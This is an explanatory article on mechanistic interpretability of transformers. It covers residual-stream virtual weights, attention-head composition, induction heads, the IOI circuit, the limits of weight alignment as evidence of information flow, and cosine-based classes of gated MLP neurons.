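# Reading transformer circuits from weights: what similarity between components shows about information flow

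## How transformer components read from and write to a shared vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithm the trained weights carry out. Most of its results come from running a model on chosen text and observing or altering the values that appear inside it (the activations). Another approach uses no text and instead compares the weights of one part of the model with the weights of a later part, to find out which parts can pass information to each other.

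Comparing a transformer's components makes sense because they all communicate through one vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of this that most later work uses.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a single vector. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use to try out methods, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus a vector for its position. Then come 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of 3,072 neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every head and every neuron computes something from the vector and adds its result back in. Nothing overwrites anything, so at any depth the vector is a running sum:

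stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier neurons

The shared vector is called the residual stream. The unembedding matrix turns its final sum into logits. This step is linear, apart from a normalisation described below, so the logits also split into one contribution per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows.

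The residual stream does no computing, and Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel. Whatever a component adds stays there until a later component adds the opposite. Any component can therefore directly influence any later one, even ten layers on, but most pairs don't have to interact. A head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 dimensions at a time, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the 768-dimensional space.

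### One writer and one reader

An MLP neuron is the simplest component. It has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, both as long as the stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. In GPT-2 this function is the GeLU, which nearly zeroes negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The input weights, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a pattern detector, are the neuron's read vector, and the output weights are its write vector. Many newer models, including Llama, give each neuron a second read vector, called the gate. The neuron then takes the dot product of each read vector with the stream, applies the nonlinear function to the gate's dot product,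 and multiplies the result by the other dot product to get its activation.

For example, a stream with four dimensions might hold the vector (1, 1, 2, 0). An early neuron has the write vector w = (0, 2, 0, 1), and its activation on this text is 3, so it adds (0, 6, 0, 3) and changes the stream to (1, 7, 2, 3). A later neuron has the read vector r = (1, 1, 0, 1), whose dot product with the stream rises from 2 to 11 after this write. The increase of 9 equals the activation (3) times r · w (also 3). Another late neuron has the read vector s = (0, 1, 1, −2). Its dot product with the stream stays at 3 despite the large change to the stream, because s · w = 0.

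So the number r · w gives the strength of the direct connection between two neurons, and it needs no text at all. For whole layers, put the write vectors of the earlier layer side by side as the columns of a matrix W_O, and stack the read vectors of the later layer as the rows of W_I. Add a second writer (1, 0, 1, 0) to the example, and the product W_I W_O is

| | first writer | second writer |
|---|---|---|
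| reader r | 3 | 1 |
| reader s | 0 | 1 |

The resulting table lists connections from neuron to neuron and no longer includes the stream's four dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they behave like ordinary weights between two layers, although the model never stores them. Using them this way assumes that nothing else interferes. If a third component adds (0, −6, 0, −3) in between, reader r's value returns to 2, while its virtual weight to the first writer is still 3.

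### What an attention head does

Neurons work at one position. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and each head has four weight matrices for the job. In GPT-2 small W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the 768 entries of the stream into 64 numbers, and W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. The first three read and the last one writes. Suppose the head is working at position i, the destination, and call the stream there x_i:

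1. The head computes a query W_Q x_i, and for every position j up to and including i (the possible sources) a key W_K x_j and a value W_V x_j.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive attention weights a_ij that sum to 1.
3. It averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

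Writing out the dot product in the second step gives (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. W_Q and W_K only ever act together, so one can merge them into the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Similarly, the head adds the sum over j of a_ij W_O W_V x_j at position i, and the product W_O W_V is the OV matrix, W_OV. In GPT-2 small, both merged matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64. The QK matrix governs which positions the head takes information from, and the OV matrix governs what it takes and the direction in which it writes it. With the attention weights held fixed at their values from a run, the head is a linear map, apart from normalisation. Matrix products can therefore show much about what heads do, but one can't multiply straight through an MLP because each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function.

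### Three ways for one head to feed another

Suppose head A is in an earlier layer than head B. Head A, with OV matrix OV_A, reads a vector u and adds OV_A u to the stream at some position. Head B reads through three matrices, and A's output can enter through any of them.

If A wrote at a source position j, the attention score that B gives to j gains the term x_iᵀ QK_B OV_A u. This is K-composition, because A has changed B's key. If A wrote at the destination i, the score instead gains (OV_A u)ᵀ QK_B x_j. This is Q-composition, and its matrix product is QK_Bᵀ OV_A. In V-composition, B attends to a position where A wrote, and B's output gains OV_B OV_A u multiplied by the attention weight. All three matrix products are virtual weights between heads rather than neurons, and the composition score is a normalised measure of the size of each.

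In V-composition, heads A and B act together like one larger head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is OV_B OV_A, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Q- and K-composition instead change where B attends, an effect no single head can reproduce.

The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Ann Lee" and, much later, "Ann" again. In an early layer, a previous token head attends from each token to the one before it, and writes information about "Ann" into the stream at "Lee". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ann" forms a query that matches the key at "Lee", which carries this information. The head therefore attends to "Lee", and its OV matrix raises the logit of "Lee". The mechanism depends on K-composition, because without the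 previous token head, nothing at "Lee" would match "Ann". Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Word statistics could not have helped with random tokens, so this is good evidence for the mechanism.

### Normalisation and crowding

Layer normalisation complicates everything that one computes from weights. Before a component reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. All of these operations except the division are the same on every text, and researchers fold them into the read weights that follow. The division depends on the whole vector, and therefore on the text. At a given position, it scales everything that enters a layer by the same factor.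 This preserves the contributions' relative sizes but makes paths through different layers hard to compare, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 and other newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the mean.

The other complication is that the stream has limited space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every stream dimension, and so do the later layers. This is one reason to expect superposition, in which the model stores more features (properties of the text, each with its own direction) than the stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

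A two-dimensional space can hold three features if each is represented by a unit vector 120 degrees from the other two. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of −0.5. When only the first feature is present, its reader gets 1 and the other two readers get −0.5, which a nonlinear function can remove by setting negative numbers to zero. When two features are present at once, each of their readers gets only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as features are rarely active together, a condition that *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* also gives. But it creates accidental connections between components, called interference weights. For example, the virtual weight between the writer of the first feature and the reader of the second is −0.5, although that connection does nothing useful.

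### Testing a connection on real text

Researchers test whether a component matters for some behaviour by changing it while the model runs. Ablation removes the component's output. The crude version sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with this method in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts.

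In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests a single connection. It changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver, holds all other heads at their original values, and measures the effect on the output. MLPs between the two heads still react to the change, so the "direct" effect can include influence that passes through their neurons. A virtual weight between the same two heads excludes that influence, and the two methods can disagree for this reason alone.

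### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used these tools to study one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI), and their results have become a standard reference for checking methods meant to find connections between heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy in a later run. The two figures probably measure different things, since the first compares only the two names, and the model gives the correct name a mean probability of just 49%.

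According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They traced this procedure backwards from the logits and sorted the heads by what they do. The table gives the main heads of five classes, with layers and heads numbered from zero. S1 and S2 stand for the first and second "John", and "end" for the last token.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Output goes to |
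|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → S1 | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | values of S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | S2 → "went" | values of S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | end → S2 | queries of name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | end → "Mary" | logits |

Duplicate token heads and induction heads both detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy what they attend to. The task is appealing as a test largely because these steps involve all three kinds of composition.

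We can know that two heads connect without knowing what information passes between them. The S-inhibition heads pass on partly the name "John" but mostly its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching from altered sentences, and found that position had more than twice the effect on the logit difference. The induction heads here also point at a position, whereas in Elhage and colleagues' account they continue a sequence.

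The circuit used as the answer key is also incomplete. It has 26 heads, including two that lower the correct name's logit and eight backups. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Run on its own, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, but a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently. The work barely examines the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first are removed.

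### Why leave out the text

The larger limitation of such a study is that it describes the model on only one kind of sentence. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeats "Mary", the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too. The analysis does not cover this pattern because the original sentences could not have produced it.

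Because a model's weights are the same whatever the text, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) hope to use them to find properties that hold globally, without choosing any inputs. The computation in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* is manageable. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, which makes 28,512 possible connections through queries, keys and values, and each requires a matrix product that is computed only once. However, to check their measure of how far two heads use the same part of the stream, Yamagiwa and colleagues used the IOI head classes, which came from experiments on fifteen sentence templates.

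## The steps from aligned weights to a claim about function

Yamagiwa and colleagues needed experiments to check a measure computed from weights, because a strong connection in the weights doesn't show how the model uses it. When researchers say that one component "sends information" to another, they can mean any of four things. In the earlier example, the early neuron with write vector w = (0, 2, 0, 1) and the later neuron with read vector r = (1, 1, 0, 1) have a virtual weight of 3.

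1. A direct connection is possible. The virtual weight isn't zero, so activity in the early neuron can change the later neuron's dot product.
2. Information flows along the connection. On real text, what the early neuron writes changes what the later neuron computes.
3. The flow changes the output. Without it, the model would give different probabilities for the next token.
4. The connection has a particular function, for instance passing on that a sentence is in the past tense so that the model picks the right verb form.

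Weights alone settle only whether a direct connection is possible. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour), draws a similar line with terms from neuroscience. Two heads can have structural connectivity, meaning that one writes where the other reads, and still pass nothing relevant to the task. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible writer and reader pair in seven models from their weights, and accepts that the resulting map charts "potential connectivity, not traffic". (This is a different Wang from the one who led the IOI study.)

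To get from a possible connection to a change in the output, one has to assume all of the following:

- The writer is active on the text in question.
- The reader is active, or near its threshold, at the same time. For two neurons this also means at the same token position, since neurons can't move information between positions.
- Nothing in between cancels the written vector.
- The reader's nonlinear function passes the change on.
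- The output depends on what the reader then writes.

Each of these can fail while the weights stay exactly as they are.

### Ways for an aligned pair of neurons to fail

Suppose the rest of the stream adds up to (1, 0, 2, 0), which gives the later neuron a dot product of 1. For simplicity, let the neurons use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the early neuron has an activation of 3, it adds 9 to that dot product, and the later neuron's activation is 10 instead of 1. The first row of the table shows this case. In the other rows the virtual weight is still 3, but removing the early neuron makes no difference to the later one.

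| Situation | Early neuron's activation | Its contribution | Other input | Later neuron's activation | Later neuron's activation without the early one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection works | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Never active together: at a name | 3 | 9 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Never active together: at a full stop | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Another neuron erases the message | 3 | 9 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
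| Reader stays below its threshold | 3 | 9 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

In the pair that is never active together, the early neuron responds to names and the later one to full stops. At a name, other components lower the later neuron's input so much that adding 9 does not activate it. At a full stop, the later neuron is active, but the early neuron contributes nothing. Both neurons could be active in every sentence of a corpus, so an experimenter has to compare them position by position to see that they are never active together.

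The erasing neuron sits between the early and later neurons. It has the read vector (0, 0.4, 0, 0.2) and the write vector (0, −2, 0, −1). When the early neuron adds (0, 6, 0, 3) to the stream, the erasing neuron's dot product with it is 3, so it adds (0, −6, 0, −3). This contributes −9 to the later neuron's input, which together with the original 1 gives the −8 in the table. The message is erased only because the erasing neuron reacts to the early one. If it added the same (0, −6, 0, −3) on every text, the later neuron would start 9 lower, but a strong enough message would still get through. For example, an early activation of 5 would produce a later activation of 7. Trained models contain neurons whose weights suit them to erasing.

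Two reasonable experiments give different answers here. If we remove the early neuron completely, the erasing neuron's response to it also disappears, and the later neuron's activation stays at 1. If we remove only the early neuron's direct contribution to the later neuron and hold the erasing neuron's output fixed, the later neuron's dot product drops from 1 to −8. The direct path contributes 9, and the path through the erasing neuron contributes −9. An experimenter who tests only the direct path would conclude that the early neuron affects the later one, although its net effect in the intact model is zero.

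In the last row, the message raises the later neuron's dot product from −10 to −1, which ReLU still turns into zero. If a second writer also contributed 9, the dot product would be 8, and removing either writer would switch the later neuron off. So whether a connection carries anything can depend on a component outside the pair. GPT-2 uses GeLU, which is almost 0 at −10 but about −0.16 at −1, so the positive virtual weight would slightly lower the later neuron's activation. Gated neurons, as in Llama, can also block a message. When the nonlinear function of the gate's dot product is zero, the neuron multiplies its other dot product by zero, however well that read vector aligns with the writer.

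### A message that softmax ignores

For heads, the nonlinear function is the softmax that turns attention scores into attention weights. Suppose head A attends to the first token from every position. This is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the first token when there is no earlier match. Head A then writes the same vector at every position. Through K-composition, this vector adds the same number to the score that a later head B gives to every source position.

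Suppose B's scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into attention weights of 67%, 9% and 24%. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, while adding 5 only to the second raises its weight to 94%. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves the general result that attention depends only on the differences between scores. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses the same property to show that adding a constant vector to every key doesn't change attention. Head A supplies such a constant, yet the product of A's OV matrix and B's QK matrix can be arbitrarily large, because it doesn't depend on A's attention pattern.

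Head A can still affect B through the query. Wang splits B's score into four parts: one without A, one where A enters through the key, one where it enters through the query, and one where it enters through both. If A writes the same vector everywhere, the key part and the part with A on both sides are equal at all source positions, so they cancel in the softmax. The query part remains because it depends on what else is at each source position. With layer normalisation, A's contribution is not quite constant, because the stream is divided by a different number at each position.

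Softmax can also hide an important connection. Suppose B's attention scores for two positions are 10 and 0, and the whole 10 comes from head A. B gives the first position 99.995% of its attention. Increasing A's contribution by a tenth raises this to 99.998%, while removing A lowers it to 50%. Elhage and colleagues warn that methods based on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, can therefore miss what an induction head depends on.

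The model also applies softmax to its logits to get probabilities, so a message can change the logits without changing the probabilities. If the later neuron in our pair adds 0.2 to every logit per unit of activation, a rise of 9 in its activation raises every logit by 1.8 and leaves every probability the same. Removing a component can also have little or no effect on the output because other components compensate, as the backup heads did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

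### How well alignment predicts effects in trained models

These examples prove that alignment is not sufficient, but they don't show how often it misleads. Wang measured how strongly the activations of aligned neurons correlate in GPT-2 small, counting a pair as aligned if the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector have a cosine of at least 0.5, ignoring sign. On natural text, these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. So it's unlikely that most aligned pairs are unused. The correlation is much weaker evidence that information flows between them, because two neurons that respond to the same words would correlate even without a connection. Also, an absolute correlation can't distinguish neurons that are active together from neurons that are active at different times.

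Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested alignment against effects on the output. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then took 81 later units, mostly neurons, and made two measurements on each:

- From the weights, they computed how closely the unit's read weights align with a core neuron's write vector, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer.
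- By intervention, they measured how the unit's contribution to the verdict changed as they moved the core neurons' activations from their values on one statement towards their values on its opposite.

The rank correlation between alignment and the size of the measured effect ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. These correlations are high for a measure computed without any text, and they are good evidence that alignment is informative about what a model does.

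This result is limited, though, because alignment predicted how the effects ranked but not their values or signs. Of the 68 units with a reliable effect, 52 opposed the core neurons' signal rather than passing it on, and only 16 reinforced it. The choice of units probably also raised the correlation, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "wrong", which were already well placed to change the verdict. The correlation could be lower for an arbitrary aligned pair.

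The control group illustrates that the reader has to come after the writer. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B had an alignment 14 standard deviations above that of random readers, but it sits in the same layer as the earlier core neuron, so neither core neuron can send it anything. Its measured effect was about 68 times smaller than expected from the trend for later units.

### From an effect to a function

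Suppose that every premise holds and the connection does change the output. There are usually still several functions it could have. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, "Ann" and "Bob", with a previous token head A that feeds the keys of a later head B. We can multiply out the weights to get a table of how much A's message adds to B's score, with a row for the current token and a column for the token before the source position. Three different models might have these tables:

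| | Model 1: before source, Ann / Bob | Model 2: before source, Ann / Bob | Model 3: before source, Ann / Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token Ann | 5 / 0 | −5 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| Current token Bob | 0 / 5 | 0 / −5 | 5 / 0 |

In model 1, B attends to places where the preceding token matches the current one, as an induction head should. In model 2, B avoids those places, and in model 3 it attends to places where the preceding token is different. All three tables have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), about 7.1, so a measure based only on the size of the connection would not distinguish them.

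Elhage and colleagues faced this problem in their two-layer model. They first noticed the induction heads because of their large K-composition, but they point out that large K-composition gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. Their account of induction did require positive eigenvalues, because the heads have to match identical tokens. They therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the connection. In our example models, these are 5 and 5 in model 1, −5 and −5 in model 2, and 5 and −5 in model 3. In the real induction heads, they were overwhelmingly positive. This supports the proposed function much better than a high score does, because the function could have failed the test.

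Even then, the weights describe what head B would do if the right information arrived. Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* makes this point about single heads. The QK matrix gives a structural preference for certain positions, but only activations can show whether the head attends to them on the inputs of interest. Finding out what a message contains may take a separate experiment, as it did for the S-inhibition heads, which turned out to pass on a position more than a name. A connection can also change the output without being useful to the model.

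### Information flow between orthogonal neurons

So far the weights were aligned and the information failed to arrive. It can also happen the other way around. The early neuron with w = (0, 2, 0, 1) and the later neuron with s = (0, 1, 1, −2) have a virtual weight of exactly zero. Now put a neuron from an MLP in between, with read vector (0, 1, 0, 0) and write vector (0, 0, 1, 0):

1. The stream starts at (1, 0, 2, 0), and s gets a dot product of 2 from it.
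2. The early neuron, with an activation of 3, changes the stream to (1, 6, 2, 3). The dot product with s is still 2.
3. The intermediate neuron gets a dot product of 6 and adds (0, 0, 6, 0). The stream is now (1, 6, 8, 3), and the dot product with s is 8.

Without the early neuron, the intermediate neuron would have stayed at zero and the later neuron at 2. The early neuron therefore has a substantial effect on the later neuron, even though their weights are orthogonal. We can find this path from two virtual weights, 2 for the first step and 1 for the second. But their product isn't a reliable measure of the whole path, because the intermediate neuron is nonlinear and would pass nothing on if it had a bias of −7.

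In GPT-2 small, seven MLPs and six layers of attention heads lie between a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9. A message from the first head to the second can pass through any selection of these 13 blocks in order. Even if we count each block as a single unit, that makes 8,192 possible routes, only one of which is direct.

Ordinary activation patching can't separate direct influence from indirect influence, since changing a component affects everything after it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching instead. Path patching still includes indirect influence if the MLP outputs are allowed to change, as they were in the IOI study and in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). If the two orthogonal neurons above were heads, this kind of path patching would show a connection between them. That would not be evidence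 against a weight measure that scored the pair zero, since their direct connection is zero.

Naming the path avoids the confusion. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. To test a path, the experimenters run the model on a sentence whose first year ends in 01 and substitute the resulting values along that path only. They can alter what the MLP in layer 10 sends directly to the logits while layer 11 still receives the original values. They can also alter what the attention heads in layer 10 send to the logits through that MLP, an indirect path like the one in the example.

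### Is alignment necessary?

Mechanistic Validity's *B04 — Weight Alignment* calls high alignment between one head's main output direction and another's main input direction "a necessary condition for sequential composition". Wang similarly writes that a writer can influence a later reader "precisely when" their subspaces align. The example with the intermediate neuron contradicts both statements if they are about influence in general, so they can be true of the direct path at most.

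Even along the direct path, one component can strongly affect another without high alignment. A virtual weight of 0.1 with an activation of 90 contributes 9, the same as a virtual weight of 3 with an activation of 3. Comparing only the main directions is even riskier, because it can miss a strong direct connection. Suppose a head writes in the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) with strength 2 and in (0, 1, 0, 0) with strength 1.9. A later head reads from (0, 0, 1, 0) with strength 2 and from (0, 1, 0, 0) with strength 1.9. Their main directions have zero alignment, but their second directions connect them with strength 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61.

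The direct path requires the product of the output weights and the input weights to be nonzero. Wang proves that his score, a generalisation of the composition score, is zero exactly when this product is zero. But the weights of a trained model almost never multiply to exactly zero, so this condition rules out hardly any pairs. In practice, researchers choose a cutoff and treat pairs that score below it as unconnected. That may be a sensible way to search for connections, but a low score doesn't prove that a connection is missing.

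### What the weights do establish

Alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for one component to influence another, but the weights determine the direct linear path between them exactly. Apart from the scale factor from normalisation, a virtual weight of 3 multiplies the signal along that path by 3 on every text.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) builds on this fact. A transcoder is a trained replacement for an MLP that has many more units, few of them active at once. Each unit has one read vector and one write vector. As with neurons, the direct contribution of an earlier unit to a later one is the earlier unit's activation times the dot product of its write vector and the later unit's read vector. The paper treats the result as the contribution to the later unit's activation, which is correct only if that unit is active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract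 Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explicitly states that, for transcoders that keep only their most active units on each input, the formula applies when the later unit is among those kept.

The same limit applies to virtual weights in general. They describe the connection between two components through the residual stream, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the nonlinear functions remain inside the components. For two heads, the product of their matrices gives the direct contribution for every vector the first head might read, but it doesn't show which of those vectors occur.

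Exact facts of this kind are useful for ruling out large direct effects. If a virtual weight is 0.01 and the early neuron's activation never exceeds 10, its direct contribution to the later neuron never exceeds 0.1. We need some data to find the maximum activation, but we don't need a separate experiment for each of the thousands of later neurons that might read from the early one.

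## Comparing the input and output weights of MLP neurons

The virtual weight between two neurons is a dot product. Studies of neuron weights usually report cosine similarity instead, and the two measures can support different conclusions.

### Dot product and cosine

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

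cos(r, w) = (r · w) / (|r| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The write vector w = (0, 2, 0, 1) and the read vector r = (1, 1, 0, 1) from the earlier example have a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 3 / (√5 × √3), or about 0.77. If we shrink the write vector to (0, 0.2, 0, 0.1), the cosine is still 0.77, but the dot product falls to 0.3 and the early neuron needs ten times the activation to have the same effect.

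The dot product measures the strength of a connection, while the cosine measures only how closely the directions match. The cosine is easier to judge because two random directions in a stream with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. A neuron's dot products with other neurons can also change even when the network's computation doesn't, because one can often lengthen the neuron's read vector and shorten its write vector to compensate.

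### A neuron compared with itself

We can also compare a neuron's write vector with its own read vector to see what the neuron does to the feature it detects. No information flows from the write vector back to the read vector, since the neuron reads before it writes.

Take a ReLU neuron without a bias, and suppose its dot product with the stream is p, a positive number. It adds p times its write vector, so afterwards the same dot product is

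p + p (r · w) = p (1 + r · w)

The erasing neuron from the earlier example has the read vector (0, 0.4, 0, 0.2). The table gives it four different write vectors, with p = 3 each time.

| Write vector | Cosine with read vector | Dot product with read vector | p before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 → 6 |
| (0, −1, 0, −0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | 3 → 1.5 |
| (0, −2, 0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 3 → 0 |
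| (0, −4, 0, −2) | −1 | −2 | 3 → −3 |

A positive cosine between a neuron's input and output weights means that the neuron strengthens the feature it detects, and a negative one means that it pushes in the opposite direction. The size of the push depends on the dot product of the two weight vectors. Three of these neurons have a cosine of −1, but one halves the feature, one erases it and one reverses it.

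Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some MLP neurons have very negative cosines between their input and output weights. They suggested that these neurons do "memory management", clearing information out of the residual stream so that later layers can use the space. They added that a neuron might delete information only in certain contexts. They mentioned this in passing and ran no experiment on it.

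### Neurons with a gate

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses this idea to classify every neuron in a model. It studies gated neurons like those in Llama, which have two read vectors, called the linear and gate vectors. Each neuron takes the dot product of both vectors with its input, then multiplies the linear result by a nonlinear function of the gate result. In most of the models studied, that function is Swish, f(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, but dips to about −0.28 in between.

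The three vectors give three cosines: linear read with write, gate with write, and gate with linear read. Only the first has a sign that means something by itself. Reversing both the linear read vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged, because the activation and the write vector both change sign. But it flips the sign of both cosines that involve the gate, so gate–write cosines of 0.7 and −0.7 can belong to neurons that do the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze therefore ignore the sign of the gate–write cosine.

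The gate also affects what the remaining sign means. Let p be the dot product of the linear read vector r with the stream and z that of the gate. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron changes p to

p (1 + f(z) (r · w))

If the gate is open (z is clearly positive) and r · w is positive, p moves away from zero, whatever its sign. If r · w is negative, p moves toward zero, at least while f(z) (r · w) stays between −1 and 0. When z is slightly negative, f(z) is also negative, so the two effects swap.

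| Gate's dot product z | f(z) | p before | p after, if r · w = 0.5 | p after, if r · w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.76 | −0.24 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.27 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | −1.73 | −2.27 |

The reversed effect is much weaker, but it does occur in a real model, as one of the case studies below illustrates.

Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as nonzero if its absolute value is above 0.5, which gives six classes. The last column is calculated from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

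| Class | Linear read–write cosine | Gate–write cosine, ignoring sign | Effect with the gate open | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | high | strengthens a feature that both read vectors pick up | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | near 0 | strengthens one feature if another is present | 34.7% |
| Depletion | negative | high | weakens a feature that both read vectors pick up | 0.2% |
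| Conditional depletion | negative | near 0 | weakens one feature if another is present | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near 0 | high | adds or removes the gate's feature, depending on the linear read | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | near 0 | writes in a direction that neither read vector detects | 54.6% |

The gate–read cosine follows from the other two cosines in clear-cut cases. Where it doesn't, Gerstner and Schütze keep the neuron in its class but label it "atypical".

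In most neurons the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found several such neurons in which both vectors seem to detect the same concept, which they call double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If both read vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation on about half of all possible inputs. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), a strong positive activation requires both entries to be positive, which is true of only a quarter, so the neuron can detect its concept more precisely. Two weight vectors with a cosine of zero may therefore still have related meanings.

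### Enrichment early, depletion late

Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, which takes under a minute per model. In all 12, the median linear read–write cosine is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last few layers, fewer neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, and those that do tend to be depletion or proportional change neurons.

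Some models depart from this smooth pattern. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, and the share rises again to about 25% in layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, which make up 17% of layer 9.

I wouldn't read too much into the exact shares, since the cutoff of 0.5 falls in the middle of a continuous population. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines, they found no separate cluster around zero. Many "orthogonal output" neurons are in the same cluster as the conditional enrichment neurons, just below the cutoff. Cosines close to 1 or −1 are also rare. A write vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the read vector has only 36% of its squared length along the direction that the neuron detects, so most of what the neuron writes lies in other directions. Gerstner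 and Schütze therefore call this enrichment rather than amplification. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" might add "Dublin".

Gurnee and colleagues found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, has its depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze take the difference as a sign that gated models are organised differently. They may be right, but GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data, size and normalisation, and nobody has varied the gate alone.

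### What six neurons do on text

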